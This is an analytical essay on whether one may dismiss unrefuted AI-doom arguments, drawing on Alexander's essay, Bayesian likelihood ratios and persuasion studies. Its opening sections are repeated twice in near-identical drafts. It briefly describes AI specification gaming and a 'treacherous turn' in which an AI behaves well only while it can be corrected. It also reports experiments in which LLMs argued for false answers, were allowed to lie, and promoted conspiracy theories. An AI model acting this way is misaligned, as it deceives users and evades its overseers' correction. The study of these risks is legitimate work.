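# Epistemic learned helplessness and arguments for AI doom: may you decline to be moved by an argument you cannot refute?

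## What is epistemic learned helplessness?

Epistemic learned helplessness is the policy of not changing your mind in response to a persuasive argument, even one you cannot answer, because you have learned that false arguments persuade you too. The phrase in this sense comes from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander posted on LiveJournal in January 2013 and reposted, with slight edits, in June 2019. The essay is mostly about fringe history, but other people have since applied the policy to the argument that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. It is not obvious whether the policy is rational there, because someone who follows it will avoid many clever errors but will also disregard any true warning that comes only as an argument.

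### Alexander's essay

A friend in business complained to Alexander that he could not find people to hire with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that if someone shows you a valid argument, you ought to accept the conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander nodded along, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue the average high school dropout on almost any topic, from almost any position, until she could only protest that everything he said fitted together but she still knew he was wrong, and that other people could do the same to him.

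Alexander knew this from reading pseudohistory when he was young, including *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they were devastating, and he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted the book, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

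Alexander got out of this by reading other crackpots, not through the clarity of the mainstream historians' case. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. At most one of these theories could be right. Alexander could see from this, without any knowledge of the Bronze Age, that he was gullible about ancient history, so he stopped judging such theories himself. If you bring him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from what historians believe, he will agree that it makes complete sense but still refuse to change his mind, because he defers to the professors of archaeology.

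Your prior is the probability you give a claim before taking a new argument into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it determines how far the observation should move you from your prior. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* (2001) gives an example in which a fair coin determines how many of a hundred numbered cubicles are occupied. On heads, every cubicle gets an occupant, and on tails only the first ten do. You find yourself in one of them without knowing how the coin fell, so your prior for tails is 50%. Then you open the door and read the number 7. You had a one in ten chance of finding that number on tails and a one in a hundred chance on heads. The likelihood ratio is therefore ten to one in favour of tails, and your probability for tails rises to about 91%. In these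 terms, Alexander claims that in ancient history the observation "this argument convinces me" has a likelihood ratio of about one, so his prior should stay where it was.

Deference goes further than keeping your prior, because it means adopting the judgement of others in place of your own assessment of the arguments. Alexander does both, taking his prior from archaeologists, but a person can do one without the other. The rule to keep your prior includes no method for finding a good one, so a person with nobody suitable to defer to can follow it and hold on to whatever he believed beforehand. Alexander half concedes this problem when he remarks that, in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird.

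### Doctors, engineers and philosophers

Alexander thinks responsible doctors show the stance at its best. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest and most exciting studies, and then that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong (he gives no source for the figure). He thinks the second complaint explains the behaviour in the first. Doctors don't trust a plausible finding until it has held up in repeated studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and they have institutions that sift the results and tell them what to conclude.

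The 2013 version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* includes a worry that he dropped from the 2019 repost. The book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* had made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong, and he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss it along with Velikovsky's work. I think this admission makes the earlier version better.

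## What is epistemic learned helplessness?

Epistemic learned helplessness is the policy of not changing your mind in response to a persuasive argument, even one you cannot answer, because you have learned that false arguments persuade you too. The phrase in this sense comes from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander posted on LiveJournal in January 2013 and reposted with slight edits in June 2019. He was writing mostly about fringe history, but other people have since applied the policy to the argument that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. It is not obvious that the policy is rational there. Someone who follows it will avoid many persuasive errors, but will also fail to act on any true warning that comes only as an argument.

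### Alexander's essay

A friend in business had complained to Alexander that he could not find people to hire who had the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought you should accept the conclusion of any valid argument, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue the average high school dropout on almost any topic, from almost any position, until she could only say that everything he said fitted together but she still knew he was wrong, and that other people could do the same to him.

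Alexander knew this from reading pseudohistory when he was young. One of the books was *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East and also believed Venus had been a comet. The book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals were devastating when he read them, and he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted. This went on for several more rounds.

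Alexander got out of this by reading other crackpots, not through the clarity of the mainstream historians' case. Some of these writers were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. At most one of these theories could be right, yet every one had felt like proof. He didn't need to know anything about the Bronze Age to conclude that he was gullible about ancient history, so he stopped judging such arguments himself. If you bring him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from what historians believe, he will agree that it makes complete sense, but he will still take the archaeology professors' word over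 it.

Your prior is the probability you give a claim before taking the new argument into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false, and it determines how far the observation should move you from your prior. In an example from Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* (2001), a fair coin decides how many of a hundred numbered cubicles are filled. On heads, every cubicle gets an occupant, and on tails only the first ten do. You find yourself in one of them without knowing how the coin fell, so your prior for tails is 50%. Then you open the door and read the number 7. The chance of this was one in ten on tails and one in a hundred on heads. The likelihood ratio is therefore ten to one in favour of tails, and your probability for tails rises to about 91%. In these terms, Alexander claims that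 in ancient history the observation "this argument convinces me" has a likelihood ratio of about one, so his prior should stay where it was.

Deference is a further step, in which you adopt the judgement of others in place of your own assessment of the arguments. Alexander keeps his prior and also defers to archaeologists, who are his source for it, but a person can keep a prior without deferring to anyone. Someone with nobody suitable to defer to can follow the rule just as faithfully, and he will hold on to whatever he believed beforehand, whether or not it was well founded. Alexander partly concedes this problem when he remarks that, in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird.

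### Doctors, engineers and philosophers

Alexander considers responsible doctors the best example of this stance. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest and most exciting studies, and then that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. (The figure is hearsay, and he gives no source.) He thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many turn out to be wrong. They don't trust a plausible finding until it has held up in repeated studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and they have institutions that sift the results and tell them what to conclude.

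The 2013 version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* has a worry here that he left out of the 2019 repost. The book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* had made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong, and he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss it along with Velikovsky's work. The omission is a pity, because this is where the stance is weakest. It defers to an establishment, which doesn't help when the argument is that the establishment is wrong.

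Alexander puts terrorists at the opposite end from doctors. He recalls a study, which he doesn't name, that found them disproportionately well-off and college-educated, with many engineers among them. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, report a similar result. Among violent Islamists with a degree, engineers are three to four times as common as their share of university students in Islamic countries would predict. Alexander guesses that a sufficiently smart engineer has never been burned by an argument above his skill level, so he has no defence ready when he meets a really good argument for terrorism. His guess is consistent with the figure, but Gambetta and Hertog favour a different explanation, which combines engineers' relative deprivation in the Islamic world with a certain mindset.

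He says even the smartest people he knows decline to live by three philosophical arguments. Bostrom's simulation argument holds that you are almost certainly living in a computer simulation, unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors or nearly all of them choose not to. The doomsday argument, which is not about AI, applies the cubicle reasoning to the whole human race. About 60 billion people were born before you, which is much less surprising if humanity will total 200 billion people than if it will total 200 trillion. In Bostrom's illustration, which uses these figures, a 5% prior probability of early extinction rises to roughly 98%.

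The third is Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return, supplied by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day, so the expected gain is nearly a hundred days. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over, which most people would not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give such a mugger five dollars. Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known proponents of the AI doom argument, so the reflex Alexander describes is not confined to people who want to dismiss that argument.

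Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against any of the three, but he had also never met anyone who fully accepted them and lived accordingly. The closest example was a man he knew of only through a friend, who had taken up fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager.

### The limits he sets

Alexander does not recommend the stance for everything. He trusts his own reason in most cases, "other than infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks less educated people should apply the stance much more widely, since any politician or smooth-talking businessman could otherwise argue them into anything. He estimates that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, "taking ideas seriously" (acting on a conclusion because the argument for it seems good) is the wrong strategy, or at least the last skill they should learn.

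He also thinks it would be bad if everyone adopted the stance. People who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but they are the only people who can discover that a basic, seemingly unquestionable belief is wrong and publicize it enough that everyone else starts to consider the possibility. A reader who adopts the stance is therefore relying on people who haven't adopted it to check such beliefs.

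In the comments under the 2013 post, Alexander narrows the scope further. One commenter objected that arguments are models of reality and that you should test them against it. Alexander replied that testing was the difficulty, because you can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe, though he agreed that crackpots do worst on questions anyone can easily test. Another commenter, Chris Hallquist, had followed the dispute between creationists and biologists and found that it does eventually become clear who is right. Alexander called that a special case, because his prior for evolution was already overwhelming and a community that includes expert biologists has answered creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistorians. Based on these replies, the stance is for questions that are hard to test, where you start out unsure and the experts have not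 published an answer you can read.

A third commenter, celandine13, thought the whole policy too pessimistic and gave AI as her example. She had been confused about "strong AI", so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research, until she was fairly sure her picture was more or less accurate. Her rule for a strange claim that would be interesting if true was to check Wikipedia and read one scholarly paper, then read more if she was still uncertain. She did not say what she had concluded about AI.

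### The AI doom argument

Alexander's essay does not discuss AI risk, but people now use his reasoning to decline the argument for AI doom, which runs roughly as follows. Developers are building ever more capable AI systems, and may in time build some that surpass people at most tasks. They train a system towards an objective that they can specify, and it may satisfy the specification in a way that defeats the purpose, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call specification gaming. If a very capable system ended up with the wrong goals, gaining power would help it reach them. So would behaving well for as long as its developers could still correct it, so good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of good behaviour later (the "treacherous turn" problem). If the system could also improve itself, its abilities might grow beyond anyone's understanding. Humanity could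 not learn from a permanent mistake and try again. Grey and Segerie present these as risks, and hold that early examples already exist in current systems. People who argue for AI doom add that the bad outcome is probable. Definitions of that outcome vary a little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll on how such arguments move people, asked for the chance that very advanced AI causes humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered".

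### Two other uses of the phrase

Grey and Segerie also use the term "epistemic learned helplessness", but for something different. They expect AI-generated text and images to make checking so laborious that people stop trying to find out what is true. This is also called *reality apathy*, a term that appears in *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a study of what experts fear from AI disinformation. One policy adviser in the study worried that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". Alexander, by contrast, believes that there is a truth about the Bronze Age and that archaeologists are the people to ask. He distrusts only his own ability to find it by reading clever books.

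He borrowed the term from an older use in psychology. In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania found that dogs which had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, where they only had to jump a small hurdle. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how Seligman and Maier looked for the cause. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received exactly the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not end them, and a third group received none. Only the dogs without control later failed to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that an animal learns when an outcome is equally probable whether it acts or not, and then stops trying.

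Alexander's position has the same form. True and false arguments convince him about equally often, so he stops evaluating them. But he chose this policy and thinks it fits the facts, whereas the psychologists were describing an impairment. Baratta and colleagues now believe that prolonged shock produces the passivity by itself, and that animals can instead learn that they have control. Alexander's reasoning doesn't depend on the older theory, but the experiment is still relevant to it. The dogs were shocked in a place they could not escape, then failed to escape from a different box when they could. Similarly, Alexander learned that he was gullible about ancient history, and anyone who applies his lesson to AI needs some reason to think that their judgement is as bad there.

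## When is a convincing argument no evidence?

Alexander defends his refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* by arguing that if a false argument sounds just as convincing to him as a true one, then convincingness is no evidence either way, and ignoring it is "the correct Bayesian action". The inference is valid, but the premise has to hold exactly. Simple arithmetic shows how much the conclusion changes when the premise is only roughly true.

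### The calculation

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To update, you multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The observation here is "I find this argument convincing".

Suppose you start with a 2% probability of AI doom (a number picked for easy arithmetic) and then read an essay you cannot fault. If such an essay would convince you half the time whether or not its claim was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and you stay at 2%. If it would convince you 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Your odds then rise from 1:49 to 1.2:49, which is about 2.4%. A ratio of 5 would bring you to about 9.3%, and you would need a ratio of 49 to reach an even chance.

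Alexander is right that you can find an essay completely convincing and still think its conclusion improbable. People often miss this because they confuse how reliable they are with how confident they should be. Suppose a reader is convinced by five in six arguments for true claims and one in six arguments for false ones. She judges correctly five times out of six, and her likelihood ratio is 5, but when an essay convinces her of something with a 2% prior, her confidence in it should be 9.3%, not 83%. In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) accuses the school of philosophers who hold that your confidence should match your expected reliability of making this mistake, which statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

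Alexander's policy goes further than this. He will "totally refuse to change my mind or admit even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Only a ratio of exactly 1 would justify refusing to change his mind, and that is a strong assumption. Someone with a ratio of 1.2 is a very poor judge of arguments, but he should still change his mind a little. Even a ratio of exactly 1 wouldn't justify refusing to admit the slightest possibility, because someone who keeps a prior of 2% is admitting a 2% possibility.

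An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves you from 2% to about 2.4%. Few decisions depend on that difference, so rounding the ratio down to 1 is usually harmless if you do it once. But ten independent arguments of that strength have a combined ratio of about 6.2, which would move you from 2% to about 11%, while someone who rounded each one down would still be at 2%. Ten arguments for AI doom would not be independent, since they share premises and would rely on the same weaknesses in the reader, so the true figure would be lower than 11% but still above 2%.

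If the ratio is exactly 1, bad arguments are as uninformative as good ones, which I doubt many people who invoke that ratio would accept. Arguments convince the reader in the earlier example 60% of the time when a claim is true and 50% when it is false, so they fail to convince her 40% and 50% of the time. For her, a failure to convince has a ratio of 0.8 and lowers her 2% to about 1.6%. Anyone who thinks AI doom less likely because its advocates argue badly has assumed that the quality of an argument is connected with the truth, and so should think doom slightly more likely when they argue well.

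A weak argument can count against its own conclusion when it comes from an advocate. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model a listener who allows for the speaker's wish to persuade, and find that a weakly favourable argument can lower the listener's belief. The natural explanation is that an advocate would have used a stronger argument if she had one.

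In some cases the likelihood ratio is 1. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and a clever arguer who works for whichever owner pays him more. The arguer writes down his conclusion before he looks for reasons, so it is evidence only of who made the higher bid. The conclusion of a curious inquirer who examined the boxes first would depend on how they looked. But even if the arguer's choice of conclusion is no evidence about the diamond, the strength of his case might be, because he may find it harder to make a good case for the empty box.

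### Arguments that had to compete for your attention

Alexander calls Velikovsky's book among the best of its genre, which is presumably partly why he came across it. Most arguments for strange conclusions are hardly read. The ones that reach you have usually spread further than many others, partly because they are persuasive, and this selection effect can reduce a fairly high likelihood ratio almost to 1.

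Suppose an attempt to argue for a claim produces a convincing argument with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. If you hear one attempt and it convinces you, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises your probability for the claim from 2% to about 7.5%. Now suppose fifty people made independent attempts, and you learn only that at least one succeeded. If the claim is false, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.92. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one success is nearly 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.08.

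| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 2% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 50 | nearly 1 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 2.2% |

The same formula is well known in medical statistics. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used it to work out how far you should trust a finding when many teams have looked for one. In his example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real, so the prior for any one variant is 1 in 10,000. A single study with a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm raises this twelvefold, to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams do similar studies and one of them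 reports a link, Ioannidis puts the probability at 1.5 in 10,000, hardly more than before anyone had done any research. (His own formula gives about 2.5 with these inputs, but the point survives.)

The model makes several assumptions that are worth checking before you use it to dismiss an argument, including that people try equally often to argue for the claim whether or not it is true, and that their attempts are independent. If the fifty essays are rewordings of a single essay, they count as closer to one attempt, and the ratio stays closer to 4. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.05. If an attempt to argue for a false claim convinced you only once in a thousand times, fifty attempts would lower the ratio from 200 to about 20, which is still strong evidence. Selection makes a convincing argument worthless as evidence only if fifty attempts to argue for a false claim would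 be likely to produce one.

The assumption that fails most often is that you know only that at least one attempt succeeded. If you know that five or more of the fifty succeeded, the ratio is about 9.5, and your 2% becomes about 16%. If you know that exactly one succeeded, the ratio is below one in a thousand, which is strong evidence against the claim, because a true claim should have produced about ten successes.

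Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis. They took prior odds of 1 to 10 and weak studies that detect a real effect only 20% of the time. If at least three of ten such studies are positive, the probability that the effect is real rises to 74%. With prior odds of 1 to 100, reaching 70% takes five positive studies out of ten, or eight out of fifty. They add that these calculations require researchers to report their failures as well as their successes. Nobody registers failed attempts to write a convincing essay, so someone counting arguments this way will seldom know how many attempts there were. It is also hard to tell whether two essays contain two arguments or one.

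Ioannidis had also concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where more teams are at work. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, replied that more studies produce more false findings in total, but not a higher proportion of them. They are right if you pick a study without regard to its result, and the same is true of arguments. If you choose one of the fifty essays blindly and it convinces you, the ratio is still 4, however many others there are. It falls to 1.08 only if some process picked out the winner for you. So it matters how you came by the argument. An essay that a thousand people shared because it frightened them has been much more heavily selected than one a friend happened to write for you.

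### Conviction and content

Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis's model uses only whether a result is "significant", meaning that its p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) is at most 0.05. A result with a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one that barely passes, but the model gives them the same weight. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that 0.05 is the one many fields use. Whoever is right about medicine, the objection also applies to Alexander's calculation, because "I find this argument convincing" reduces a whole argument to a similarly crude yes or no. A reader may be very bad at that overall judgment but quite good at checking parts of the argument.

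One premise of the AI doom argument is that a system can satisfy the objective its developers specified in a way that defeats their purpose. You can look up recorded cases of this, and confirming that they happened takes little judgement. Suppose you think such cases would certainly turn up if AI doom were true and would turn up half the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 2% prior to 3.9%. This ratio doesn't depend on how well anyone wrote the essay, but it does depend on your guess about how often the cases would turn up if doom were false. If you think they were bound to turn up anyway, they aren't evidence about doom. You also can't check every premise this way. It is much harder to look up whether a very capable system with the wrong goals would behave well until nobody could correct it.

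Your ability to check an argument also depends on your expertise. Velikovsky's premises were about ancient texts and dates, and an Egyptologist could have checked them one by one. Alexander estimated that he would have needed thirty years of study to do the same. He could observe only that the argument convinced him, so the crude calculation was the right one for him.

Going by reliability alone is a problem when you have more to go on. In one version of a philosophers' case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Someone then tells them that people in their condition get such questions right only 60% of the time. If each of them goes by reliability alone, both end up 60% confident in opposite conclusions, and Anton gets no credit for having read the evidence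 correctly. That seems wrong to many philosophers. The trouble with giving him credit is that Ana also thinks she read the evidence correctly. Checkable content helps because Ana can discover her mistake by redoing a sum or looking up a source.

Facts that you have checked can still mislead you if someone else picked them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, landing heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. I flip it ten times and tell you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how I chose which flips to report. If I had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, it is 89%. If my rule was to report three heads whenever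 there were at least three, it is about 59%. If I reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is about 6%.

The remedy is to see the other flips, which for an argument means looking for facts its author left out or hearing from someone with a motive to supply them. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, though he adds that real questions often have more. He also warns against rejecting anything you dislike by saying "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it". Someone already arguing against AI doom probably knows the best points on his own side, so when he meets an inconvenient fact, he can't assume that the author is hiding another fact that would cancel it.

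### When opponents look for a flaw and fail

If capable people have tried and failed to refute an argument, their failure is also evidence that it is sound, whether or not the argument convinces you. Suppose these critics would find a flaw 80% of the time if there was one, and would never mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. They would always fail to refute a sound argument and would fail to refute a flawed one 20% of the time, so their failure is five times as likely if the argument is sound. If the subject is so hard that they would find only 20% of flaws, their failure is only 1.25 times as likely if the argument is sound, and is little better as evidence than your own failure to refute it.

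Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search for alternatives to a theory raises the probability that the theory fits all observations, past and future. The failure makes it more probable that few alternatives exist, and if few exist, the theory already in hand is more likely to be right. They have in mind theories such as string theory, which nobody can test directly with present technology but which physicists trust partly because they have looked for an alternative and not found one. But they also show that the failure can be evidence that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and that it may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

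Dawid et al.'s proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the original proof begs the question, because it can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without direct tests.

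Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, extend the proof from theories to arguments. If you have looked for a good argument for a claim and found none, this can count against the claim, provided that you would have been more likely to find one if more existed. The same theorem applies to the claim's negation, so a failed search for good arguments against AI doom can count in its favour. They add that you generally have to count both searches, so someone who counts the fact that nobody has refuted the AI doom argument also has to count the fact that nobody has disproved the opposite conclusion.

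The critics must also have searched. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell describes why they often haven't. One of his examples is the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent. People who find such a claim unconvincing drop out at various steps of the case for it, so those who reach the end are mostly believers. If 30% of the remaining readers leave at each of five steps, 17% are left at the end. The other 83% had objections, or at least doubts, but most never wrote them down. The believers would therefore see few careful rebuttals whether the argument was good or bad, which means that silence from people who left early has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

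When careful rebuttals do exist, their failure is evidence for the argument only if you can tell that they failed, or know somebody who can. Alexander couldn't tell with Velikovsky, because the rebuttals and the replies to them convinced him in turn.

### Can you trust your estimate of the ratio?

An obvious objection is that Alexander's conclusion, "my likelihood ratio is about 1", is itself a judgement that he reached through an argument he found convincing. If he is right that he can't judge arguments about ancient history, such as Velikovsky's, perhaps he can't judge his own reliability either.

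One version of the objection is that this kind of self-doubt is incoherent. If you are more than 99% sure of something, and know that you are, you can't also think there is a 5% chance that you're wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several attempts to escape this problem. Alexander doesn't need most of them, because his confidence in Velikovsky's conclusion stays low throughout. He notices that the book feels convincing, but treats that feeling like a reading from a thermometer he knows is faulty.

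He can tell that the thermometer is faulty because the crackpots all convinced him and contradicted one another. He could notice the contradiction without judging any of their theories, since even someone who is very bad at assessing books about the Bronze Age can see that two of them disagree.

This lets him estimate how often false arguments convince him, but not how often true ones do. The first rate is enough to limit the ratio, because true arguments can't convince him more than 100% of the time. If false arguments convince him 80% of the time, the ratio is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a 2% prior can rise to at most 2.5%. I think this is the best answer to the objection, though it supports the claim that the ratio is close to 1, not that it is exactly 1.

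The objector can ask how reliable Alexander is at estimating his own reliability, and then how reliable he is at estimating that. *Second Guessing* (Roush 2009) gives a rule for when to stop. In Roush's example, an eyewitness is 95% sure that he saw John commit a murder, then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. He should lower his confidence to the probability that a claim like this is true when someone like him is 95% sure of it. (This probability already reflects how often such claims are true, unlike the five-in-six reliability that misled the reader above.) Suppose it is 70%. To correct himself again, he would need to know how often he is right when he starts at 95% and corrects himself to 70%, and he almost certainly has no such record. Each further correction requires a narrower set of past cases, and Roush thinks he should stop when the evidence runs out, which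 it soon does. Alexander has evidence about how he responds to books on ancient history, but none about how well people assess such evidence after reading incompatible crackpots, so he can stop after one correction.

The objection is stronger against people who have no record of their own and assume the worst. Not knowing your ratio doesn't make it 1. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, you are useless at judging arguments, and they convince you half the time whether their conclusions are true or false. In the second, you are fairly good, and they convince you half the time when their conclusions are true and 10% of the time when they are false. On average, an argument has a 50% chance of convincing you if its conclusion is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio is about 1.7, which raises your 2% to 3.3%. To get a ratio of exactly 1, you would have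 to think that you might be worse than useless, convinced more often by arguments for false conclusions than by arguments for true ones, and that this possibility exactly balances the chance that you are any good. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends her rule to uncertain evidence of this kind.

To apply Alexander's reasoning to AI, you can therefore repeat his test by reading the best case you can find that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone, and then the best case that it won't. If each one convinces you completely while you are reading it, you have been convinced of at least one false conclusion, which is some reason to think that your ratio on this subject is low. If reading one shows you serious flaws in the other, you have some reason to think that your ratio is higher. Two essays are a very small sample, though, and Alexander had read several incompatible theories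 before he stopped trusting himself.

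## Do false arguments persuade as well as true ones?

Alexander's evidence that false arguments convince him as well as true ones is his memory of books he read when he was young. Psychologists can test the same thing in other people by having someone argue for an answer the psychologists know to be right or wrong, and counting how often listeners are convinced. The likelihood ratio is the share of listeners convinced of true answers divided by the share convinced of false ones. In the few experiments that measure both shares, the ratio ranges from slightly below 1 to almost 3.

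### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked just over 1,000 Americans up to 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard enough that a pilot group got only 47% right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each. The adviser was usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the last of the four experiments, some advisers were other participants given the same task.

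The table shows how often advisers won over people who had started with the other answer. Jones and colleagues don't report likelihood ratios, so I calculated those in the last column.

| Adviser | Convinced of a true answer | Convinced of a false answer | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Another person, defending the answer they had chosen themselves | 56% | 43% | 1.3 |
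| Another person, defending the answer they had rejected | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| LLM, all four experiments | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| LLM, listener 50% sure of the other answer (model estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| LLM, listener 90% sure of the other answer (model estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |
| LLM, stating its answer without reasons | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

Alexander's premise is nearly right for the LLM. If it convinces someone, that is very weak evidence that its answer was correct, and would raise a prior probability of 2% to only 2.3%.

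The premise looks wrong for human advisers, whose overall ratio of 2 would raise 2% to 3.9%. But most of the advantage for true answers came from advisers defending answers they had rejected, who were very unpersuasive when the answer was false. When advisers defended their own answers, the ratio was 1.3, and the underlying difference was small enough to be chance. That row is the most relevant to the AI doom argument, because most people who make it believe it. Listeners may notice when someone is defending a claim he thinks is false, but they get no such clue from someone who sincerely believes a false claim.

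Listeners who were half sure of their answer were about as easy to talk out of a right answer as a wrong one. Listeners who were 90% sure were harder to persuade when they were right, presumably because they knew something they could test the argument against. But you can't tell from your own confidence whether you have such knowledge, because when people said they were at least 90% sure, 45% of their answers were wrong.

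Jones and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers, so their participants may not have tried very hard. But *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar vulnerability in people taking an online quiz for a reward. Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised their accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones.

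### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested beliefs that people care about more than quiz answers. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the gap between those two effects could easily be chance. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, yet participants rated the chatbot's arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them.

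You can calculate a likelihood ratio from the share of people who moved a long way, though not from average shifts. Arguments against the theory moved 16% of listeners by 40 points or more, and arguments for it moved 7% that far. If you treat all the theories as false, the ratio is about 2.3 (my arithmetic again). A very large change of mind may therefore be better evidence than a moderate one. I would not rely on this much, because participants started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Costello and colleagues also noticed the pattern only after the first experiment, although it recurred in the later ones.

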